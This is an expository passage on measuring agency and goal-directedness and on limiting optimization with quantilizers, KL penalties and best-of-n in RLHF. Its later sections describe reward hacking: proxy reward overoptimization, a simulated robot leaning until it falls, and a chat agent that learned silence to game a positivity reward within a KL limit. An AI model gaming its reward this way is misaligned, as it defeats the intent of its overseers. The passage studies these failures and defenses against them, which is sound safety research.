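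The universal prior also limits how strongly behavior can count as evidence of agency. A program that takes a goal and works out the best actions is itself a device. If that program is c bits long, adding c bits turns any agent description into a device description, so the odds in favor of agency can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long one watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting devices by a prior that also penalizes computation time. But agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This may be a sensible adjustment, but the observed behavior doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

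### Goals that fit any behavior

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) presents a more general obstacle. In its framework, an observer chooses both the system's goal and the environment the system supposedly believes it is in. Every system then has at least a trivial interpretation as a rational agent, and a behavior is uniquely best under some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic.

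A randomizing policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, which are all optimal if the mixture is. For the other direction of the proof, suppose a deterministic system believes, much like Leike and Hutter's paralyzed AIXI, that departing even once from its actual behavior will make success impossible. Its actual behavior is then the only rational one.

McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*. Their technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. The theorem rules out using optimality for some goal as a test of agency, but it is less damaging to a test that penalizes complicated goals, as Kosoy's measure does. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge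 that their own framework doesn't determine which interpretation is more natural, and suspect that the answer lies in the limited resources of real agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a system fits the model someone used to describe it, and that goal-directedness isn't an objective property. They add that modeling a single decision-maker fails when two mice each choose a route by guessing what the other will do, and that the game-theoretic alternatives quickly require too much computation. Dennett took a milder view. He wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Both points hold for MEG. Once someone has fixed the options and the variables, anyone can verify that the mouse scores 0.19 nats, but the mouse's behavior doesn't determine whether it has two options or ten.

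### Separating effort from ability

A system can also fail because it lacks the ability rather than the motivation. Since MEG for a known goal depends only on average utility, it can't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could do if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual return − return from random action) / (return from full use of its abilities − return from random action).

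If random action earns 10 points, an agent that earns 16 when its abilities would allow 18 scores 0.75 for goal-directedness. A weaker agent that earns 14 and can do no better scores 1. To estimate abilities, Everitt and colleagues test an agent on each part of a task separately, then simulate how well it would do if it combined the parts properly.

Random action still scores zero. Adding harmful options that the agents never take might reduce what random action earns to 2 points, which would raise the first agent's score to 0.88. The second agent would keep its perfect score, so full use of one's abilities is a more stable reference point than partial use. Rajcic and Søgaard hope that accounting for ability might resolve cases like the stone, but for a stone the formula divides zero by zero, which is undefined.

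Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, drop the random baseline and compare an agent's moves on a grid with the best possible ones. They also decode the agent's internal picture of the grid, to judge its moves by where that picture seems to place the goal. One of their measures is the share of moves that are optimal. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal, so an agent that moves at random scores 50 percent. In a narrow corridor, where only one move is optimal, it scores 25 percent. The same score can therefore be stronger evidence of goal-directedness in the corridor than in the open grid.

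Another of their measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. When several moves are equally good, Arghal and colleagues define the optimal policy as choosing each with equal probability. An agent that always goes up when up and right are equally good makes no mistakes, but its divergence from that policy is 0.31 bits.

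## Choosing the variables and the boundary of the agent

Calculating one of these scores requires choosing the variables and deciding which of them belong to the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse always chooses right.

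The agent can include only the mouse's choice, which leaves slipping in the environment, or the mouse's whole movement, including any slip. Here, empowerment takes the mouse's position as the sensor reading, and MEG takes cheese as the goal. The scores below follow from the definitions of the two measures.

| What counts as the action | Empowerment | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
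| The movement | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |

The mouse always makes the best choice available, but that choice gives it poor control over its position. Its movement controls its position perfectly but is the best movement only three times in four. Redrawing the agent's boundary so that the movement, rather than the choice, counts as its action therefore raises the score for control and lowers the score for optimality, even though the mouse and the ice are the same.

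Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every attribution of agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from an account on which a system has agency if a boundary separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment made beforehand, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. They describe their argument as "purely philosophical" and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

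### Where the agent ends

Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick held by a person can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. To show that such choices affect the mathematics, they rely on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). Jiang considers programs that learn to play video games and shrink each screen image before processing it. The shrinking can count as part of the program or part of the game, and the program behaves the same either way.

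The choice of boundary may still change what one can prove about the program. In Jiang's smallest example, a situation is equally likely to be of type A, which gives a reward of 1, or type B, which gives 0. There is only one action, and the program always predicts a reward of 0.5. If the two types count as distinct inputs that the program treats alike, every prediction is off by 0.5, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the average reward is at least −0.5, which is useless because rewards here can't be negative. If the environment instead merges the types before they reach the program, there is one situation with an average reward of 0.5. The prediction is then correct, and the same theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5.

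The choice of boundary can also change the best achievable reward. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two buttons gives a reward of 1. An agent that sees the result gets 1 every time, while an agent that doesn't see it gets 0.5 on average. In a simulation, the coin is a random number generator, and we can draw the boundary so that the generator's state counts as visible to the agent. POWER is an average of optimal values, so it depends on where we draw the boundary.

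But some quantities stay fixed. Always pressing the left button earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary lies, and Jiang notes that the same holds for the expected return of any fixed policy from the usual starting conditions. Jiang also proves a replacement for the standard theorem that guarantees 0.5 in the first example under either boundary. (Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the list of quantities that vary. That proposition is really about whether data can verify one of the standard theorem's assumptions, but the list does appear elsewhere in Jiang's paper.)

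One could object that a new boundary just picks out a different object, just as a person weighs more with a coat than without one. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

### Finding agents by experiment

One way to identify the source of action is to use Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

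Kenton and colleagues turn this definition into a procedure for causal models, which consist of variables and arrows showing direct influence. Each variable also gets a mechanism, which describes how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism for the mouse's direction is the mouse's rule for choosing it. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether any other mechanism responds. A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts to changes in another variable's mechanism, but stops adapting once the decision has no effects. The other variable is a utility, something the agent values for its own sake, if the adaptation continues after the experimenter cuts off that variable's effects.

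A small model shows how much can depend on one variable. A mouse smells cheese on the left or the right and walks toward the smell. The variables are the side of the smell, the mouse's direction, and whether it gets the cheese. An experimenter tries three changes:

1. The smell comes from the left more often. The mouse's rule, "walk toward the smell", stays the same.
2. The cheese is now always on the side opposite the smell. After some trials, the mouse walks away from the smell, so its rule has adapted.
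3. The mouse gets cheese at random, whichever way it walks, and the experimenter varies how often. The mouse has no reason to change its rule.

Direction is therefore a decision, cheese is a utility, and the procedure finds an agent. If we leave the cheese out of the model, the two remaining mechanisms are the frequency of each smell and the mouse's rule. Neither responds to the other, so the procedure finds no agent, only a device that converts smells into movements. It also finds no agent if we merge direction and cheese into one variable, "what happened to the mouse", because the adaptation is then hidden inside a single mechanism.

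In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which then reads correctly or not. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

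Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent can be identified with one plausible set of variables where another "refutes the presence of an agent". The thermometer example doesn't support this, since all three models contain an agent. The smell model comes closer, but "refutes" is still too strong, because leaving out the cheese removes the one experiment that could have revealed the adaptation. Failing to find an agent without that experiment is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Kenton and colleagues' guarantee that their procedure will find a decision holds only if the model includes the utility or something on the path to it.

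The result also depends on how much of a system's history one includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, the thermostat behaves as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known the heater would cool, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a trained policy that no longer changes and the training process that produced it.

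*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that the procedure finds an agent when a model includes mechanism variables, but not when an essentially identical model omits them. MEG avoids this problem because it does not use mechanism variables, although someone still has to specify the decision variable.

### Goals, adaptation and a gap in the argument

Abel and colleagues point out, as McGregor and colleagues did, that any behavior fits some goal. For example, one can say that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock, and a goal that assigns zero reward to everything makes every behavior optimal. They conclude that separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires an arbitrary reference point.

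Behavior alone doesn't determine a system's goal, but calling the goal "arbitrary" goes too far. The all-zero goal, for example, gets a MEG of zero for any list of actions. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that intervening on a system can narrow down its goals. Cases are harder when two reasonable standards give different results, as with the thermostat, which scores well compared with random action but is borderline compared with simple devices.

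For adaptivity, the example is a fixed policy that maps each input to an action. The policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the mapping itself has to change. This seems to be mostly an ambiguity in the word "adaptive", since people who use it differently can agree that a thermostat reacts to temperature and doesn't learn from experience.

The four claims are also weaker than the conclusion. Abel and colleagues conclude that *any* measurement of agency needs a frame, but they claim only that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, and that "there exist cases" in which the choice of variables matters. Even if all four conditions vary between frames, whether a system counts as an agent might not. For example, if every frame that gives a rock a meaningful goal also makes something else the source of its action, the rock lacks agency in every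 frame. Proving the conclusion would require specifying which frames are admissible and which combinations of commitments they allow.

### Merging states and causal emergence

Researchers have argued over a similar problem in work on causal emergence, the idea that causal relationships can be stronger in a coarse description of a system than in a detailed one. Erik Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) measures causal strength by effective information. This is the mutual information between the state a system is set to and the state that follows, when the system is set to each of its states with equal probability.

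In one of Hoel's examples, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and the eighth always leads to itself. The system's effective information is about 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, called this "a normalization issue" in 2017. Equal weights on the eight states give the merged group a weight of 7/8, but Hoel resets it to 1/2. If the interventions have the same distribution at both levels, the gain disappears:

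| Distribution of interventions | Eight states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Equal weights on the two groups | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left with the bottom right. With inherited weights, the data-processing inequality rules out any gain from merging. Empowerment wouldn't increase either, because the channel capacity is 1 bit at both levels. Hoel had already written that the choice of model can "warp" the intervention distribution, but saw this as how a coarse model uses more of the system's capacity.

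In *a primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel replied that inherited weights would make the strength of a light switch depend on how many atomic arrangements count as "up" and how many as "down". If "up" had seven times as many, a perfectly reliable switch would score 0.54 bits instead of 1. Experimenters usually try both positions equally often, without counting atomic arrangements first. Hoel also conceded that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure.

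Hoel is right about how people test switches. But the two figures then come from different experiments, so the higher one doesn't show that the coarse level has causal influence that the detailed level lacks. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, similarly concludes that only the description has changed. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, add that interventions on merged states can be ambiguous. If a model merges a drug that raises blood pressure with one that lowers it, the effect of "take a drug" depends on the mix of the two, and Hoel's averaging uses a mix that doesn't come from the system.

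Later work moved away from effective information. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) found gains from merging under many measures and several intervention distributions, except for overall effective information under the distribution of states that actually occur, a case Aaronson had raised.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) lists the original theory's reliance on effective information, which uses a uniform distribution, as an unresolved problem and rebuilds the theory on sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect without that cause. In the eight-state example, merging states into groups raises average sufficiency from 0.25 to 1 and average necessity from 0.89 to 1, even if the groups inherit their weights from the original states.

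This version therefore avoids Aaronson's objection in that example, but most of the gain comes from replacing the hard task of predicting which of seven states comes next with the trivial one of predicting that it will be one of the seven. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a correction from other recent work that also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. The merged group would do badly on that test because it predicts the next detailed state with probability 1/7.

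### Relative like velocity?

Dependence on a frame doesn't by itself make agency arbitrary. Velocity is relative too, and nobody thinks a train's speed is a matter of opinion. Once someone has chosen the variables, experiments can show that a model of agency is wrong. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to each change. (Another fails when two agents share a utility, and the procedure then counts a person and a robot assistant as one agent.)

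"Discovering Agents" applies its procedure for identifying agents to a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that follows the critic's advice. A detailed model of the system contains two agents, one that seeks accurate predictions and one that seeks high predicted rewards. A coarser model contains a single agent that seeks reward. Both models are accurate. A third model, in which only the critic is an agent, is wrong and would lead a safety analyst to conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its reward.

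Some frames can also be more useful than others. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) argues that some scales are privileged because they capture a system's dynamics better. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice of frame, but they leave the question open.

The comparison with velocity fails at the next step, converting between frames. Converting a velocity requires only the velocity itself and the relative motion of the two frames. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the ground. (Near the speed of light the formula is different, but just as exact.)

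The closest equivalent for causal models is a map from a detailed model to a coarse one that respects interventions. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between structural causal models*, reviews several definitions, which share the idea that intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. Such maps discard detail, so one generally can't invert them. Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, note that most definitions fail when the map merges interventions that have different effects, as the two blood pressure drugs do.

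Even a map that works perfectly converts models rather than scores. Suppose a display has four lamps in a square, with one lit at a time. One switch moves the light between left and right, another moves it between top and bottom, and each has 1 bit of influence over the display. In a coarser description that records only left or right, the first switch still has 1 bit and the second has none. No formula could turn the old scores into the new ones, because the old scores were equal and the new ones differ. The new scores have to be calculated from the detailed model.

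## Limits on optimization relative to a reference policy

A base measure can also describe actual behavior, such as that of human workers or of a language model before further training. Designers use such a reference policy to limit optimization. They let a system pursue a goal only within a certain distance of the reference policy, whose behavior they already trust.

Some researchers want to limit optimization because written goals leave things out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market but doesn't include avoiding a crash.

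### Quantilizers

The announcement describes the quantilizer, an alternative by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It ranks actions by expected utility under the written goal, keeps the top fraction q of a base distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution describes what people would do and q is 0.01, the quantilizer acts as people do in the best 1 percent of cases, as judged by the written goal. It imitates people when q is 1, and its choice approaches the highest-ranked action that people ever take as q approaches zero.

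If the base distribution gives no single action much probability, every action the quantilizer takes is in the top fraction q of that distribution. Its optimization power, in Yudkowsky's sense, is therefore at least −log₂ q bits, or 6.64 bits for q = 0.01.

The limit comes with a guarantee. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) a cost that the written goal leaves out and that is never negative. Keeping a fraction q and rescaling it to total weight 1 multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

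Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

If the base policy's expected cost is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1, even if the cost function is unknown.

Taylor also proved that no strategy with an equally good worst case does better than a quantilizer under the written goal. A strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does has a worse worst case, because that action might cause all the harm. When every action is capped at 1/q times its base probability, a strategy gets the most utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows, as a quantilizer does.

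### What the guarantee needs

The base policy has to be quite safe for the bound to be useful, because the bound multiplies the base policy's probability of disaster by 1/q. If people cause a disaster 2 percent of the time, the bound for q = 0.01 is 2, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption that the base policy has a low expected cost, arguing that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't often commit them.

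*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where trusted distributions come from. Suppose the heap holds 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks best. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten best-looking apples, so it takes the rotten one a tenth of the time. With q = 0.001, it takes the rotten one every time. MIRI hopes a quantilizer won't hand its decisions to a maximizer, because people would find that bizarre. But by the same arithmetic, if people would do it once in a thousand cases, a quantilizer with a small enough q could do it too.

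The quantilizer's guarantee covers only the choices that the base distribution describes, so it can fail when the list of actions is too coarse, even if the base policy is safe. Suppose "invest in shares" has a base probability of 0.01 and covers thousands of trades, and people choosing among them would pick one that crashes the market one time in a thousand. The base policy then causes a crash with probability 0.00001, so the bound on the risk for q = 0.01 is 0.001. If the quantilizer always invests and people choose the trade, the risk equals that bound. But if a separate program picks the most profitable trade, and that trade crashes the market, the risk is 1.

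Listing actions more finely does not by itself change a quantilizer's behavior. In Turner and Tadepalli's definition, actions that tie at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their base weights, so splitting an action into equally good variants has no effect if the variants divide its weight among them.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that quantilizing each choice separately can make a very unlikely sequence of choices likely. If a disaster takes ten particular choices in a row, each with a base probability of 0.01, people would cause it with probability 10⁻²⁰, but a system that quantilizes each choice with q = 0.01 might cause it every time. Quantilizing over complete plans with the same q keeps the probability to at most 10⁻¹⁸, but the system then has to rank complete plans.

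The proof also fails if the written goal leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of what people do has an unlisted benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unlisted harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may keep only the harmful half. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a weaker bound survives if unlisted benefits have an upper limit. Without any limits on unlisted benefits or harms, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

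Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor goals. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the system trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers got better true scores than maximizers in all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, which included a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and could only approximate the ideal version.

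### KL penalties and best-of-n

Developers of language models use a related limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training steers the language model toward responses with high predicted reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

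average reward − β D(π‖π₀).

The best policy for this objective gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward for a response multiplies its probability relative to the others by 7.4. Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure led to the same kind of reweighting. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence.

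Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the base is a looser constraint than quantilizing. A quantilizer caps the factor by which any action can become more likely, while a KL limit caps only the average logarithm of these factors. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can raise the probability of a disaster from 0.001 to at most 0.1. Its KL divergence from the base is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, and another policy with the same divergence can raise that probability to about 0.75.

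A simpler method, called best-of-n, draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. To find its KL divergence, rank all responses by reward and let u be the share of the original model's probability that lies below a given response. Under the original model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density nu^(n−1), and the average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so the divergence is

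ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Researchers long treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy. For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers. However large n gets, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most make the better answer certain. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so unlikely that the same one rarely turns up twice among the n draws.

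Best-of-n sampling gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. It can select a response only if it appears among the n draws, so no response becomes more than n times as likely as under the reference policy. With n = 16, an expected harm of 0.001 under the reference policy rises to at most 0.016.

### Wording and meaning

Developers usually calculate the KL divergence between a language model and its reference policy over strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many strings can have the same meaning, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence over strings is at least as large as the divergence over meanings. The difference is the average divergence in how the two models word a given meaning.

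Harmless rewording can therefore use up the allowed divergence from the original model. Suppose a response has 20 places where the original model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and the trained model always uses the same one. This uses 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, without changing the substance of the response. Going from an even chance of approving a loan to certain approval uses only 0.69 nats.

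Most of the divergence between best-of-16 and the original model can come from changes in wording that don't make responses correct more often. Suppose that half of the original model's responses are correct, and that the reward model scores every correct response above every incorrect one, but its scores also vary slightly with wording. If the original model is unlikely to produce the same response twice, the total divergence is 1.84 nats. Being correct more often accounts for only 0.69 nats, and wording accounts for the other 1.14.

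Measuring divergence over meanings instead of strings would reserve the allowed divergence for changes that matter, but someone would have to decide which strings mean the same thing. The system could also shift probability freely among strings with the same assigned meaning. If all bread recipes count as one meaning, the system could replace the safe ones with a poisonous one without adding any divergence. A limit over strings uses up some of the allowed divergence on changes that don't matter, but it also limits the divergence over every possible grouping of those strings.

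### True reward against KL distance

It was already well known that training too hard against a reward model can make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much worse. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against the proxies and recorded the gold reward.

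The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β as constants fitted for each set-up, the curves were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats and returns to zero at 16. Gao and colleagues fitted this form to data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

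Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and also to reach the point where further optimization lowered it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize. They noted that changes unrelated to reward can increase KL divergence, and that small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior greatly. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings.

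The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods' win rates well. Correcting for response length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

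The 2022 curves didn't show how large the KL allowance should be for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL allowance in nats, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

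σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K follows from a standard inequality, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K). The part with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so no one can use the data to do better than picking the best relevant response among those.

The useful allowance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If p is 0.001, the allowance is about 6.4 nats with 300,000 comparisons and about 8.7 nats with 3 million. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance, but the recommended allowance still applies only to one reference model and one way of counting responses.

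Recording the divergence properly is also difficult. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold reward against saved KL values, but some of these are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. The processing behind the values could not be fully reconstructed, and the paper doesn't fit a law to them.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The bound σ√(2K) relies on extreme rewards being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the original model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with positive a.

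Suppose the original policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new policy behaves like the original, except that it gets rewards above some high threshold more often.

| Threshold | How often the new policy exceeds it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 18.4 nats |

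The gain stays the same while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. For a normally distributed reward with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150 nats.

If the extreme rewards are errors of the reward model and true utility has light tails, a policy this close to the original can't have much higher utility than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them.

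They also prove a reassuring result. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes expected utility grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that merely average zero at every level of utility aren't enough. In their counterexample, utility is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so selecting for them never pushes average utility above 1 in the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the selection favors the upper end of that range.)

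Kwa and colleagues found the rewards of two open reward models mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but using the best one in 1 percent of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while increasing the KL divergence from the reference policy by about 13 nats. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall anyway, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility aren't independent in practice.

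One fix is to clip rewards at some maximum magnitude. This works if extreme rewards are always mistakes, but a trading system with clipped rewards would treat a large loss the same as a ruinous one.

Another is to replace KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. The Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) ln Σ π₀(y) (π(y)/π₀(y))^α.

Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. A quantilizer caps that ratio. In the table, the order-2 divergence, D₂, rises as the policy bets on rarer rewards. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that the average reward can't exceed e^(D₂/2) times the square root of the original model's average squared reward. For the reward in the table, capping D₂ at 2 nats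 limits the average to 4.7.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves similar guarantees for a class of heavy tails lighter than the one in the table. In its experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did, including when the policy attacked the reward model with odd token strings. These penalties still measure distance from the original model, so they help only if that model is safe.

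### When the reference policy is an imitation

The original language model is a stand-in for the people it learned to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a good imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule the action out. A policy that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the people.

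An optimizer can exploit this in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that starts from the universal prior over programs and updates on human behavior. For every program that might describe that behavior, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. The training data therefore fit both programs equally well. If the switch takes 30 extra bits, the switching programs still have about 2⁻³⁰ of the imitator's total weight, so an agent can follow them for its whole lifetime with a KL divergence from the imitator of no more than about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

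More training data helps very little, because it only forces the unprecedented event to be more complex, and the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem applies to an idealized imitator that no computer can run, and the danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward is harmful.

To look for a similar effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent that started from the language model Mixtral. It played a teacher in a chat and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Allowed to diverge from Mixtral by up to 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once silence had become the pattern, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so most of the divergence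 came in the first few turns. The agent also used some of the allowed divergence to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

With an allowance of 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, still preferred the original model's conversations to this agent's 85 percent of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent. When the researchers made conversations longer but kept the total allowance fixed, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence. The experiment used only a few training runs and one simple reward, and silence is a mild failure, but it shows how little divergence an agent needs to move an imitator into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow.

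Their proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator, developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it defers to a person. As long as a correct model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well with a reasonable amount of computation.

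### Loosening the limit or fixing the goal

A strict limit also rules out good behavior that the reference policy would rarely produce. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects general limits on the amount of optimization, expecting them to reduce performance too much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a divergence penalty gives near-optimal results only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough, and tries to correct the reward instead.

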